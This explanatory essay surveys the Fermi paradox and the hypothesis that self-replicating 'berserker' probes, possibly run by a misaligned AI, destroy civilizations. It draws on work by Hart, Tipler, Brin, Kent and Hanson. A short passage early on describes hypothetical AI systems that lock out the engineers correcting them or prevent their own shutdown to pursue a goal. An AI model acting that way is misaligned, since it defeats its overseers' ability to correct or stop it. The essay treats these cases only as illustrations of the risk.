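# Self-replicating killer probes as a model of misaligned AI predators

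## The silence of the sky, self-replicating probes and misaligned AI

The Galaxy holds something like 100 billion stars and is about 10 billion years old, so on many estimates it should have produced civilizations long before ours, and some of them should have spread. Yet nobody has confirmed any sign of one, whether a signal, a visit or a piece of engineering large enough to see across space. This mismatch is the Fermi paradox, and the absence of signs is called the Great Silence. One of the darker explanations is that self-replicating machines roam the Galaxy and destroy the civilizations they find. In one variant, the machines belong to a misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) that escaped its makers' control.

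The Fermi paradox is named after the wrong person. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, but he is not known to have raised the question at any other time. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, went back to letters from the three surviving lunch companions. One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi concluding that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that civilizations might die too soon to manage it. These explanations are all compatible with the existence of aliens. The phrase "Fermi's paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, two years after the astrophysicist Michael Hart published the argument it now usually refers to.

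Gray also points out that the radio silence proves little. Surveys of much of the sky had covered only about 0.3 gigahertz of the 1 to 10 gigahertz window, and most of them looked at any one spot for only minutes. Hart's argument, however, does not depend on radio.

### From absent colonists to absent machines

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space live on Earth now. He reasoned that if there were others in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonized it, as humans colonized the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

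Hart knew that this was loose, and he spent most of the paper ruling out alternatives. One is that interstellar travel is too hard. He calculated that a fusion-powered ship travelling at a tenth of light speed would set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which he thought modest. Another is that aliens have not had time to reach us. Hart imagined expeditions from Earth to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years, with each colony later sending out expeditions of its own. Without pauses the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, and if each pause lasted as long as a voyage, the time would roughly double. He rounded this up to 2 million years. The Galaxy is about 5,000 times older than that, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first spacefaring species had appeared less than 2 million years before us, as this explanation requires.

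Gray objects that the argument assumes without proof that interstellar travel is feasible, that the Galaxy would fill quickly, that Earth would be among the worlds colonized, and that the colonies would last for millions or billions of years. The last assumption is especially doubtful for living colonists, who can lose interest or die out.

Hart's argument looks less shaky if the colonists are machines. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* (1980), the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's settlers with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on. The biologist Leonard Ornstein explained in a reply to Tipler, *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), that machines avoid both the expense of supporting a humanlike crew and the crew's fragility.

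Such craft are also called von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could copy itself. A machine that carries a complete plan of itself seems to need a plan of the plan, and so on without end. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes von Neumann's solution. The machine is a box with a long tail of coded instructions that describe only the box. The box follows the instructions to build a second box, then copies the tail and attaches the copy to the new box. The tail doesn't need to describe itself, because the machine only has to duplicate it.

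Freitas then sketched a probe that could do this between stars. He enlarged Daedalus, a British design study for an uncrewed starship, until the fuelled vehicle weighed about 10 million tonnes. It would cruise at roughly 12 per cent of light speed and brake into orbit around a moon of a giant planet, where it would set down a "seed" of 443 tonnes. Over 500 years the seed would grow into an automatic factory, which would build one new probe every 500 years, with fuel mined from the giant planet's atmosphere. Freitas said the design was meant to show plausibility and was not a blueprint, and no engineer has built anything close to it.

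Tipler's probe was cleverer, a universal constructor with roughly human-level intelligence. In a passage that Gray quotes, he put the time to explore or colonize the Galaxy at under 300 million years. The argument gets its force from economics. The builders pay for a few probes, enough to ensure that one of them copies itself in another system, and the rest follows "with no further expense to the original species", in Tipler's words as reproduced by Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar exploration. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, notes that probes can continue their mission after the society that launched them has died.

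Tipler's argument changes Hart's question from why no civilization has settled here to why none has ever launched even one working replicator.

### How long it takes to fill a galaxy

If the Galaxy is 100,000 light years across and the probes stop every 10 light years, they cross it in 10,000 hops. At a tenth of light speed, each hop takes 100 years of travel. Each stop adds 500 years, Freitas's figure for growing the seed into a factory. At 600 years per hop, the whole crossing takes 6 million years.

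That estimate is slightly low, because in Freitas's design the finished factory needs another 500 years to make its first new probe. Counting both stages gives 11 million years, but the difference hardly matters when Earth is 4.5 billion years old.

| Years at each stop | Years per hop | Time to cross the Galaxy | Crossings that fit into Earth's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 11 million years | about 400 |
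| 500 | 600 | 6 million years | 750 |
| 50 | 150 | 1.5 million years | 3,000 |
| 5 | 105 | 1.05 million years | about 4,300 |
| 0 | 100 | 1 million years | 4,500 |

Faster copying helps less once copying takes less time than flying. Cutting replication time from 500 years to 50 reduces the crossing time to a quarter, but going from 50 to 5 saves less than a third of what is left, and even instant replication would leave the million years of flight. Faster copying does help early in a programme. *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* (Valdes and Freitas, 1980) found that cutting replication time from 500 years to 50 let probes explore 10 to 100 times as many stars in a given period. Its main conclusion, that beyond about 1,000 light years replicating probes beat any fleet a home world builds by itself, held for both replication times.

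If every probe produces two more, probes will outnumber the stars of the Galaxy after 37 generations. Breakdowns alone don't stop this growth. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) states that expansion continues as long as replication outpaces failure. If each probe makes three copies and half of all copies fail, the population still grows by half in every generation. The serious doubt is whether anyone can build a machine that copies *all* of itself, including its electronics, from raw rock and ice, and the table is relevant only if someone can.

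Even slow probes would have had time to reach every star in the galaxy. According to Centauri Dreams, the astronomer Jason Wright has calculated that a wave of probes travelling at the speed of the Voyager spacecraft would do so within 2 billion years. This is consistent with a simple estimate. At Voyager 1's speed of 17 kilometres a second, a hop of 10 light years takes about 176,000 years, so 10,000 hops take about 1.8 billion. In Wiley's summary, published estimates for faster probes range from 4 million to 300 million years, and the longest of these is about a fifteenth of the Earth's age.

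If probes can cross a galaxy so easily, they might also leave it. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extended the argument to the whole universe with a model that has only three settings: how often a galaxy launches such a wave, how fast the wave moves, and how early in cosmic history the first one can start. He calls a galaxy "infected" once it no longer produces observers, by whatever mechanism. The infected fraction is *f* = 1 − e<sup>−X</sup>, where *X* is the number of waves that a typical galaxy should have met by now, counting any it launched itself. In the simplified case of a universe that does not expand,

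*X* = λ*T* + (π/3) *n*λ*u*³*T*⁴,

with λ the launch rate per galaxy, *n* the number of galaxies per unit of volume, *u* the speed of the wave and *T* the time since launches became possible. The first term is the home-grown threat and the second is everybody else's. Because the second grows with the fourth power of time, very rare launches are enough.

With cosmic expansion included, Kipping finds that waves travelling at a tenth of light speed fill half the universe if about one galaxy in a million has ever launched one, assuming launches are possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If the earliest launch comes at 7.3 billion years, the required share rises to one in 240,000. Near light speed, it falls to one in a billion. These results hold only if nothing ever stops or slows a wave, and Kipping grants that our existence is a poor test of them, since observers would appear only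 in the remaining gaps. Still, the model shows that the problem remains even if the builders are in another galaxy.

### Why one exception is enough

Most proposed answers to the Fermi paradox are about behaviour: civilizations prefer contemplation to travel, or they blow themselves up, or they treat the Earth as a nature reserve. Hart replied that an explanation of this kind has to hold for every race, at every stage of its history after it learns to travel. If the inhabitants of a planet of Vega cared only for spiritual matters in 600,000 BC, that would explain why they stayed at home then, but not why they stayed at home in 599,000 BC or 598,000 BC, or why the inhabitants of Procyon, Sirius or Altair also stayed at home.

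Requiring every civilization to refrain from launching replicators is demanding. Suppose there are 10,000 civilizations, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of never launching one. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. For an even chance that none launches one, each would need to refrain with a probability of about 99.993 per cent. Wright and his colleagues call overlooking this requirement the "monocultural fallacy", a term Kipping also uses.

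In the best-known reply to Tipler, the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that no prudent civilization would build self-replicating probes, because a mutated line might turn on its makers or consume the Galaxy. Wiley answers that good engineering could suppress such mutations. But even if Sagan and Newman were right about the danger, their reply works only if every civilization is prudent, and a reckless one is the kind that would produce the worst machines.

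Wiley also estimated how many probes should already be in the solar system. His low case assumes that 100,000 societies have existed over the Galaxy's history, that one in ten sent out a single mission, and that each mission reached one star in a hundred. Even that gives 100 probes per star. The weak point is the figure of 100,000 societies, which comes from a literature that mostly assumes life is common. If there are no other societies, as Hart concluded, the estimate falls to zero.

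The argument from exceptions applies only to explanations in which each civilization stays silent independently. It does not apply if one cause acts on all of them, such as a law of physics that forbids interstellar flight or an early arrival that can suppress everyone who comes later. The "deadly probes" in David Brin's 1983 survey of the Great Silence are an arrival of that kind. The probe explanation needs only one exception, because a single builder out of thousands can make probes that silence the rest.

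### The filter and the machine

The economist Robin Hanson gave the general problem its usual name in the essay *The Great Filter*. The Great Filter is whatever makes it so unlikely that lifeless matter ends up as a civilization that spreads visibly through space. It might lie behind us. For example, if the first self-copying molecule forms on only one planet in a trillion trillion, the sky is empty because life almost never starts. Or it might lie ahead, in some invention that ruins nearly every civilization soon after it reaches our level. *The Great Filter* argues that finding extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, because the easier it was to get as far as we have, the worse our chances of getting further.

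Misaligned AI, meaning an AI that competently pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse, is a natural candidate for a filter that lies ahead. Suppose engineers train a system to bring the number of reported faults on a power grid down to zero, and it learns to pursue a low number of reports rather than fewer faults. Without any malfunction, a capable system of this kind might cut off the customers who report faults, or lock out the engineers who want to correct it.

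We can guess at part of an AI's behavior without knowing its final goal, because some intermediate goals, called instrumental goals, are useful for almost any final goal. A system whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi could use more computers and electricity. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it can't calculate while it is off. The same reasoning extends to space, because other stars have matter and energy the system could use, and self-replicating probes are an efficient way to get them.

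Misaligned AI faces two difficulties as an explanation of the Great Silence, though. The usual objection is that an AI that killed its makers would then expand and be just as visible as they would have been. Every civilization would also have to meet this fate, and the Contemplation Hypothesis failed on the same requirement. Both difficulties would ease if the AI stayed hidden and also destroyed neighbouring civilizations, because a single civilization's mistake, perhaps billions of years ago, could then explain the silence of all the others.

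## The deadly-probe hypothesis and its early statements

Tipler reasoned that if anyone else had built self-replicating probes, the probes would be here, and he concluded from their absence that nobody else exists to build them. The deadly-probe hypothesis also assumes self-replicating probes, but it holds that the Galaxy may have produced many civilizations and is silent because the probes killed them. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a survey of proposed solutions, presents the hypothesis as a dark version of Tipler's scenario in which the probes are weapons, built on purpose or by accident, rather than explorers or colonizers.

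The deadly-probe hypothesis developed in science fiction in the 1960s, with no single originator. Scientists took it up about twenty years later, when they were looking for replies to Tipler's argument. Many writers call the probes berserkers, after a series of stories by the American novelist Fred Saberhagen, who borrowed the word from the frenzied warriors of Norse legend.

### Weapons that outlived their war

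Saberhagen published the first berserker story in the magazine *Worlds of If* in January 1963. The hero must fake signs of intelligence to fool a machine testing whether anyone conscious is aboard a spaceship. Saberhagen needed an enemy for this puzzle and made one up more or less on the spot, but he kept writing about it until 2005.

The later stories give the machines a history. While humans were still in the Old Stone Age, a species called the Builders made them as an ultimate weapon to win a war against another species, the Red Race. The machines exterminated the Red Race and, very soon afterwards, the Builders, who had either failed to make themselves immune or lost their immunity through a malfunction. Since then the machines have moved through the Galaxy carrying out what remains of their programming, which is to destroy all life. Automated bases the size of asteroids build more machines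 as needed. Their decisions depend partly on radioactive decay, so an enemy who worked out their program still couldn't predict them.

The scientific hypothesis draws on two ideas from the berserker stories. First, a weapon that copies itself keeps operating after the war ends, even if nobody is alive to give it orders. Second, its makers' intentions don't reliably determine whom it kills. The Builders wanted to kill one species, but their machines kill everything, including the Builders. This mismatch makes the berserkers an early depiction of misaligned AI.

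Other parts of the stories fit the real sky badly. Saberhagen's machines are enormous and fight open battles with human fleets, so they are not hidden. They also attack life of any kind, and Earth has had life for more than three billion years. Brin pointed out in *Xenology*, a popular essay from the 1980s, that for two billion of those years the planet held only primitive single-celled organisms, and that a visiting starship could have changed everything that followed just by being careless with its garbage. There is no sign that any visitor did this or tried to sterilize the planet, so any killer machines that exist must be more selective than Saberhagen's.

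### Deadly probes in Brin's survey

*The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) brought deadly probes into the scientific debate, and *Xenology* was a popular version of that paper. Brin started from the same puzzle as Hart and Tipler, but he collected the answers that others had proposed instead of defending one. He sorted them by which quantity each answer required to be small.

His framework was the Drake equation, which estimates how many technological civilizations exist in the Galaxy at any one time:

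*E* = *R* × *f*<sub>g</sub> × *n*<sub>e</sub> × *f*<sub>l</sub> × *f*<sub>i</sub> × *f*<sub>c</sub> × *L*.

In the Drake equation, *R* is the rate at which stars form, *f*<sub>g</sub> is the fraction of them that are stable dwarf stars with planets, and *n*<sub>e</sub> is the number of suitable planets per system. The next three factors are the fraction of those planets on which life appears, the fraction of inhabited planets on which intelligence evolves, and the fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology. *L* is how long such a species lasts on its home world. Brin thought the equation left out too much, because a species that spreads is easier to meet than one that stays at home. He added the speed at which settlement expands, the survival time of colonies, and a factor *A* for whether aliens approach or avoid us.

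According to *The 'Great Silence'*, a set of lecture notes on Brin's paper, deadly probes reduce *L*, the average lifetime of a civilization. If one new civilization appears in the Galaxy every hundred years and each lasts a million years, 10,000 exist at any one time. If machines kill each civilization a century after its first broadcasts, the number falls to one.

Brin had considered the more familiar reasons for a small *L*, such as nuclear war, and did not think they were enough. Even if only one species in a hundred survived its crisis, the survivors would last a long time and should dominate the Galaxy by now. An outside attacker leaves no such survivors, because it kills careful species along with reckless ones. Probes could instead seek out young civilizations and help them, but then civilizations would last longer and the silence would be even harder to explain.

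Brin also judged the explanations by some general assumptions. One, which he called non-exclusiveness, is that aliens will differ from one another unless something forces them to be alike. Another is that the Galaxy is roughly in equilibrium, so we are not seeing it at a special moment. Most explanations violate one or the other. For example, the idea that every species loses interest in travel violates non-exclusiveness, since there is no apparent reason for them all to be alike. Equilibrium is violated if the aliens just haven't arrived yet, because we would then happen to live shortly before they do. *Fermi's Paradox* describes other explanations that explicitly reject equilibrium, in which some event set back the evolution of life across the Galaxy and too little time has passed since.

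Deadly probes violate neither assumption. Civilizations can vary without limit, because the machines bring them all to the same end, and once the machines have filled the Galaxy, it can stay that way indefinitely. The lecture notes suppose that one species in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic. Brin wrote that the release of such probes "need only happen once", and after that every other species dies shortly after discovering radio. He therefore found the hypothesis consistent with all the facts and principles he was using. It allows the factors for life and intelligence to be as large as the optimists wanted, and it doesn't require every civilization to refuse to pay for interstellar travel.

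That is a real advantage, but the facts were easy to fit in 1983 because they were mostly absences of signals, colonies and artefacts. Any hypothesis in which something reliably removes the evidence will fit them. Brin's claim about a single launch also assumes that the machines are nearly perfect. They have to keep watch for billions of years, through countless rounds of copying, without wearing out or changing their targets. If they guarded all but one in a million of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars, a civilization could still grow up undisturbed in any of 100,000 systems, and by Hart's reasoning a single one that escaped could settle everything else. The machines would then have to find and destroy a civilization that already held many systems.

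### The radio alarm

In *Xenology*, Brin described two versions of the danger. In Saberhagen's, a civilization accidentally releases something monstrous. In a variant from the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, a paranoid species that wants no competitors deliberately sends out self-replicating probes, which fill the Galaxy and wait. When the probes detect radio traffic from a new intelligent species, they home in on the signals with powerful bombs.

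Benford's version is much easier to reconcile with the history of the Earth. Bacteria and dinosaurs sent no radio signals, so the machines would have left them alone, and humans would have been safe until about a century ago.

It is also the more alarming version for a civilization that has already broadcast. Brin observed that we can't call back television programmes such as *I Love Lucy*, which are spreading through nearby space. The show's first episodes, from 1951, are now about 75 light years away. A machine 10 light years from Earth would have received them in 1961, if it could detect so weak a signal, and at a tenth of light speed it would get here in 2061. A machine 50 light years away would arrive around 2500. One already in the solar system would have detected our signals within hours. Our survival is therefore some evidence against machines already here, but only weak evidence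 against machines that have to travel. However, Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2013 that even slowly replicating berserkers would very probably have reached and destroyed us already.

Brin's paper discusses deadly probes again under the avoidance factor *A*. A civilization that knows or suspects that such machines exist may be careful not to leak radio waves. The probes would then silence the Galaxy both by killing the species that transmit and by frightening the rest.

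Brin called the idea dreadful and did not champion it. The list of seven explanations near the end of *Xenology* puts deadly probes under "Solitude", next to self-destruction, as a reason technological species might last only decades, rather than giving them their own entry. He gave far more room to what he called a migration holocaust, in which waves of settlers use up the planets they occupy and leave behind worlds where intelligence takes tens of millions of years to evolve again. The paper ends with the gentler possibility that the sky may be quiet like a nursery, because older species are taking care not to disturb a young one. Science Frontiers reprinted that passage.

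### Hiding on purpose

The idea that frightened civilizations would keep quiet later became a hypothesis in its own right. The Spanish particle physicist Beatriz Gato-Rivera reached it in 2003, in *Brane Worlds, the Subanthropic Principle and the Undetectability Conjecture*, while answering an argument by the physicist Ken Olum. Olum had argued that if we are typical observers, we should expect to belong to a civilization the size of a galaxy, since most observers would live in one. We seem not to. Gato-Rivera replied that we might be living inside such a civilization without knowing it, provided that we are not typical among intelligent observers, which she called the Subanthropic Principle, and that the Undetectability Conjecture is true.

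A follow-up paper, *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, gives the reasoning behind the conjecture. Some advanced civilizations are aggressive, so sufficiently advanced civilizations generally camouflage their planets for security. An outside observer sees no sign of civilization, or even of life, and may receive false data meant to deter it. If this is right, we can't even be sure that we are the only civilization in the solar system.

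No failed search could count against the idea that civilizations are hiding, because a perfectly camouflaged planet looks the same as an empty one. The idea also has difficulty meeting Hart's demand that any explanation based on behaviour hold for every civilization. A single civilization too proud or too careless to hide would break the silence, unless someone destroyed it.

### Hiding by selection

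Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, wrote *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent 2011) in early 2005 and sent it to *Science*, which rejected it. He set it aside until he came across Gato-Rivera's papers, then posted it with credit to her. He thought his version made the case slightly stronger because it works even if nobody decides to hide.

The argument consists of four hypotheses:

1. Life has evolved fairly often in the cosmos.
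2. Species from different planets have come into contact often enough to matter.
3. These contacts have often wiped a species out, or left it so diminished or so changed that it is no longer conspicuous.
4. Selection on the scale of the Galaxy or beyond has therefore left mostly species that a spacefaring observer elsewhere would not notice.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 species, 900 broadcast and 100 never get round to it. Predators follow the broadcasts and destroy the 900. The 100 survivors are all quiet, although none was hiding. Kent wrote that some species may survive because they lack the "wit, gumption, or interest" to announce themselves. Others may happen to look so strange that predators don't recognize them as alive.

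The predators don't need what we would call advanced intelligence either. The obvious case is a war between technological civilizations, but Kent also allowed for creatures that spread between the stars by following signs of life, though he was unsure whether they are plausible. He never mentioned self-replicating machines, but Benford's probes fit his description well, and it is easier to see how they could arise.

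This argument works only if being conspicuous gets a species killed. On Earth it often doesn't, since many animals use camouflage but many of the most successful species live in full view of their competitors. Kent answered that inhabited planets, unlike neighbouring patches of forest, are isolated and very far apart. A predator may have no easy way to find one unless its inhabitants reveal themselves, so their best way to avoid losing a fight is to stay hidden.

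The premise that radio silence protects a species is doubtful, because it holds only against predators that search only for radio signals. Life on Earth has kept oxygen in the atmosphere for about two billion years, and a predator with a good enough telescope could have noticed it from many light years away.

### The attacker's exposure

Kent saw a more serious problem with his argument. A predator can hardly attack a conspicuous planet without becoming conspicuous too. Suppose species A takes over the planet of its noisy neighbour B. Even if the attack is completely stealthy, observers elsewhere may notice that B has gone quiet. They can guess that another species now occupies the planet and may have other planets nearby that are worth taking.

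A could leave B's transmitters running. Nobody would notice the conquest, but the planet would emit as many signals as before, and Kent's mechanism would no longer explain why astronomers have detected none.

Or A could make it look as if B had destroyed itself. Kent thought this might work once or twice, but would become less believable if several civilizations in one region seemed to destroy themselves within a short time. If self-destruction normally happens in the region about once in a million years, the chance that a second civilization destroys itself within a thousand years of the first is about one in a thousand. A patient predator could space out its attacks, but then its victims would have longer to spread.

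If a watching species C works out what happened, it may want to attack A. But D and E may be watching C, so all of them, including A, have a reason to hold back. If everyone does, B can keep broadcasting, and the proposed mechanism fails to keep the sky silent.

Kent replied that this is a contradiction only if every broadcast is certain to bring destruction. In a more realistic Galaxy, some species attack anything they notice, some wait to see who else is watching, some never move, and all act on very poor information. He therefore claimed only that evolution has suppressed conspicuousness to a very large extent. He admitted that this might not be the most likely outcome even if life is common.

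He also found a motive for attack that applies to species with no interest in conquest, so the possible killers in the berserker hypothesis include agents that only want to be left alone. A noisy neighbour draws attention to the whole neighbourhood. Moving away is risky because somebody may notice you while you search for a new home. Destroying the neighbour may be safer, particularly if it is going to get louder and no powerful predator has heard it yet. If a predator has already heard it, that predator may be coming anyway, and the attack adds little to the danger.

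### Three galaxies and some advice

Kent then sketched three situations we might be living in. One is a mix of cautious predators and cautious stay-at-homes, with nobody dominant. He doubted this one because any predator that tried to dominate in the past must have failed, and if another predator defeated it, it is unclear why the winner did not take over.

In another of Kent's scenarios, a single predator species dominates and stays as stealthy as it can, perhaps alongside a few species it hasn't noticed. This is the closest of his scenarios to a hidden machine predator, and he thought that broadcasting in such a galaxy would most likely be suicidal. Exposure is mostly not a problem for this predator, since it has no equals and so has little to fear from being seen. But that makes it less clear why it would hide, and Kent's only answer was that a rational predator would avoid unnecessary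 risks.

The remaining possibility is that almost every civilization stays home out of fear. Kent couldn't predict what a broadcast would lead to in that case, but he didn't expect a friendly response.

Kent also disputed the usual reasons for thinking that aliens would be harmless. He answered the claim that advanced species are too civilized to attack by arguing that everything alive has presumably evolved to compete for resources, and that human history gives little comfort. This argument doesn't transfer directly to machines, whose goals come from their designers or from a design error, although a machine may seek resources as a means to its goals. Kent also rejected the idea that openness would show aliens we are peaceful, because even the quickest look at the Earth would reveal that our intentions are mixed and changeable.

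Even if we own nothing that an advanced species would want, we might still be attacked, because a trivial gain can justify an attack that takes almost no effort. Kent granted that a great power might not send its battle fleet to conquer the Earth, but joked that three bored alien undergraduates with borrowed lab equipment might do it as a holiday project. Self-replication further reduces the effort required of whoever launches the first probe.

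Kent concluded that deliberate messages, such as the one astronomers sent from the Arecibo radio telescope in 1974, should be banned. He thought the common defense that probably nobody is listening was irrelevant, because a message's benefit and harm both depend on someone receiving it. A one-in-a-million chance of a listener would reduce the expected benefit and the expected harm by the same factor. The relevant probability is that a listener, if there is one, would hurt us, and Kent saw no grounds for calling it negligible when any such listeners have apparently chosen to stay silent themselves.

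### Hanson's demand for an equilibrium

Kent's paper got some press attention, but two people who knew the older literature were unimpressed. One was Brin, whose response appears in The Kurzweil Library's *A Darwinian explanation for the Fermi paradox* (2011). He agreed that the explanation could be true and that people should stop sending messages for now, but complained that the idea was very old and that it was sad to see anyone claim to have invented it.

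Brin was right that the idea was old. He had discussed deadly probes and radio caution in 1983, and Kent cited neither him nor Saberhagen. But Brin summarized Kent's theory as one in which everybody hides out of cowardice, which is closer to Gato-Rivera's conjecture. Kent's main contributions are the idea of selection that works without anyone choosing to hide and the long discussion of how attackers expose themselves.

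Robin Hanson made a more fundamental criticism in *On Berserkers*. He wrote that Kent had offered "a bunch of strategy fragments", considerations that aliens might weigh in one situation or another, and that science fiction novels already contained many of these. Hanson wanted a self-consistent equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which nobody would do better by changing their own strategy. Kent had defended the lack of one by saying that a convincing model would depend on too many unknowns. Hanson answered that even an inaccurate model could teach us a lot, and he offered to work on one with anybody who had the mathematical or programming skills.

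A very crude model, with invented numbers, gives an idea of what the exercise could show. Let *r* be the risk that somebody destroys a civilization once it has become conspicuous. An attacker gains *v* from a successful attack, loses *c* if it dies, and gives itself away in a fraction *s* of its attacks. Attacking pays as long as

*v* > *s* × *r* × *c*.

While attackers are rare, *r* is low and attacking is profitable, so more species take it up. As their number grows, *r* rises, until the danger cancels the gain. The risk settles at about

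*r* = *v* / (*s* × *c*),

or at 100 per cent if the formula gives more than that. If a successful attack is worth a tenth as much as the attacker's own survival, and every attack is visible, *r* comes out at 10 per cent. Nine noisy civilizations out of ten would survive, and the sky would be full of signals. But if only one attack in ten is visible, *r* reaches 100 per cent and every noisy civilization dies.

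In this model, the kind of equilibrium Kent needed can exist only if attacks are much harder to notice than broadcasts. This could be true, since an attack may be over in a day while a civilization can broadcast for thousands of years. The model ignores distance, differences in strength and victims who hit back, any of which could change the result.

Hanson's other objection was to Kent's assumption about *v*, that an inhabited planet and its ecosystem are valuable to own. Hanson thought such a planet might be worth slightly more than an empty one, but that its inhabitants would matter mainly as future competitors for everything else. His view is plausible for living conquerors and even more so for machines, which can build from asteroids and have no use for a biosphere. If a successful attack is worth only a hundredth as much as the attacker's survival, the model produces silence only when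 at most one attack in a hundred is visible.

Hanson's point still leaves a motive to kill, but that motive is the wish to be rid of rivals instead of greed. Benford's paranoid builders had the same motive. The further a rival could spread, the more an attacker would gain by destroying it, so an attacker with this motive would want to strike early.

### The dead and the hiding

Hanson used the word "berserker" for aliens who are hiding from each other, and many people confuse this idea with that of killer probes. The hiding version has been called the dark forest since 2008, after a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. His characters derive it from two axioms: survival is a civilization's primary need, and civilizations keep expanding while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. They add that no civilization can ever be certain of what another intends, and that a weak civilization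 may leap ahead in technology before its neighbours can react. They conclude that the safest course is to destroy any civilization you discover and to avoid being discovered yourself.

The berserker and dark forest hypotheses differ mainly over what has happened to the silent civilizations. Under the berserker hypothesis most of them are dead, while under the dark forest hypothesis they are alive and keeping quiet, perhaps in great numbers. If the Galaxy has produced 10,000 civilizations, the berserker hypothesis predicts thousands of ruins and one population of machines, whereas the dark forest hypothesis predicts thousands of living societies, an unknown number of them prepared to attack.

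The two hypotheses also rest on different assumptions. The berserker hypothesis requires only one builder, and the probes can destroy victims who have never imagined them. The dark forest requires many civilizations to independently reach the same frightening conclusion, a kind of uniformity that Brin distrusted. Kent's selection mechanism makes that uniformity more plausible, because the hunters eliminate species that fail to reach the conclusion.

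The berserker and dark forest hypotheses overlap when the machines respond to signals. Some writers treat the dark forest as a special case of the berserker hypothesis, in which the probes go only to systems that show signs of intelligence. Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987) combines the two. Self-replicating machines come to destroy the Earth, and one character compares humanity to a lost infant whose crying brings the wolves. Other civilizations in such a galaxy are quiet because they have learned of the danger or because the machines have already destroyed them.

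Keeping quiet is a sensible policy for a young civilization in a dark forest, where hunters can't find a civilization they can't detect. It may also work against Benford's probes, as long as the civilization stops transmitting before they hear it. It gives no protection against machines that visit every star and inspect every planet.

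## How a replicating machine comes to kill

A machine that visits every star and inspects every planet would not necessarily destroy what it finds, but it could come to do so in three ways. Its builders may deliberately make it a weapon. They may build a harmless explorer that a copying error later makes destructive. Or they may give an AI the wrong goal, which it then copies without error along with the rest of itself.

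Of these routes, mutation requires copying that sometimes fails, while a weapon or a misaligned AI lasts only if copying is reliable.

### A weapon that works as designed

Killer probes launched by a hostile civilization can kill without malfunctioning. Wiley set this case aside because neither side in the debate he was reviewing had it in mind, so the safeguards he describes don't protect against it, and better engineering only makes the probes more effective weapons.

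Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, argued in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that ordinary caution could be enough to make builders send killer probes, even if they aren't xenophobic. He applied the prisoner's dilemma to a first contact between civilizations that know nothing about each other. Each can attack or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking scores higher whatever the other side does, so both attack, although both would have done better in peace. Players who meet repeatedly can avoid this outcome by punishing betrayal, but a civilization that loses the first round may not survive to play a second. Ellery concluded that contact of this kind "imposes a Berserker strategy".

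The conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose that attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth only 2 points, because the attack uses a lot of resources or reveals the attacker to others. Then holding back is the best reply to a peaceful neighbour, and a civilization should attack only if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to attack. So the dilemma gives some civilizations a motive to attack, but it doesn't show that every civilization has one.

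A weapon must also distinguish friends from targets for as long as it operates. Suppose the builders of killer probes exempt anyone who transmits a certain code. If their descendants have lost the code a million years later, the probes will attack them while working as designed. A looser exemption would spare some enemies too. Saberhagen's Builders may have died from a failure of this kind. Probes can therefore become misaligned without any copying error, because their orders don't adapt to changes in the people they were meant to protect.

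### A harmless probe that mutates

Sagan and Newman argued against building replicators in their 1983 paper *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. They reasoned that a long line of copies will eventually include a mutant that ignores any limit on its reproduction. That mutant would leave more offspring than the copies that keep to the limit, and its line would end up turning the matter of the Galaxy into more copies.

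According to a summary in Science Frontiers, readers were already warning in letters printed in *Physics Today* in March 1982 that space radiation could alter a probe's program and objectives, and that the machines might turn on humans as unnecessary competitors.

According to Ellery's summary, Sagan and Newman's mutants would multiply to about 10<sup>47</sup> probes within 150 generations and then start to eat each other. That number is better read as an illustration of how fast doubling works than as a forecast, because the stars of the Galaxy weigh very roughly 10<sup>41</sup> kilograms, and 10<sup>47</sup> probes made from all of them would weigh about a milligram each. Probes as heavy as Freitas's would run out of matter after about 103 doublings, or sooner in practice because they can't mine stars they haven't reached, but that would be too late to protect anyone living in the Galaxy.

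A copying error produces a killer only if it escapes detection, leaves the machine able to fly, mine and build, passes to the machine's offspring, and makes the machine dangerous. Most random changes to a complicated program just break it. An explorer is unlikely to acquire a working weapon by accident, but it could more easily lose a restraint. If a probe's program includes a rule against mining inhabited planets, an error that disables only this rule leaves a working probe that can dismantle cities with the tools it uses on asteroids.

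Tipler anticipated the danger in the paper that Sagan and Newman were attacking. He pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build machines so that a faulty copy never starts. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. The parent and offspring each calculate a number from their whole program, and the offspring shuts down if the numbers differ.

Wiley added a comparison with cancer. Filling the Galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, one per star, while a human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime. The body does 100,000 times as much copying, with safeguards that nobody designed, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. If probes were only as well protected as our cells, the chance of one turning malignant while they filled the Galaxy should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's cancer risk.

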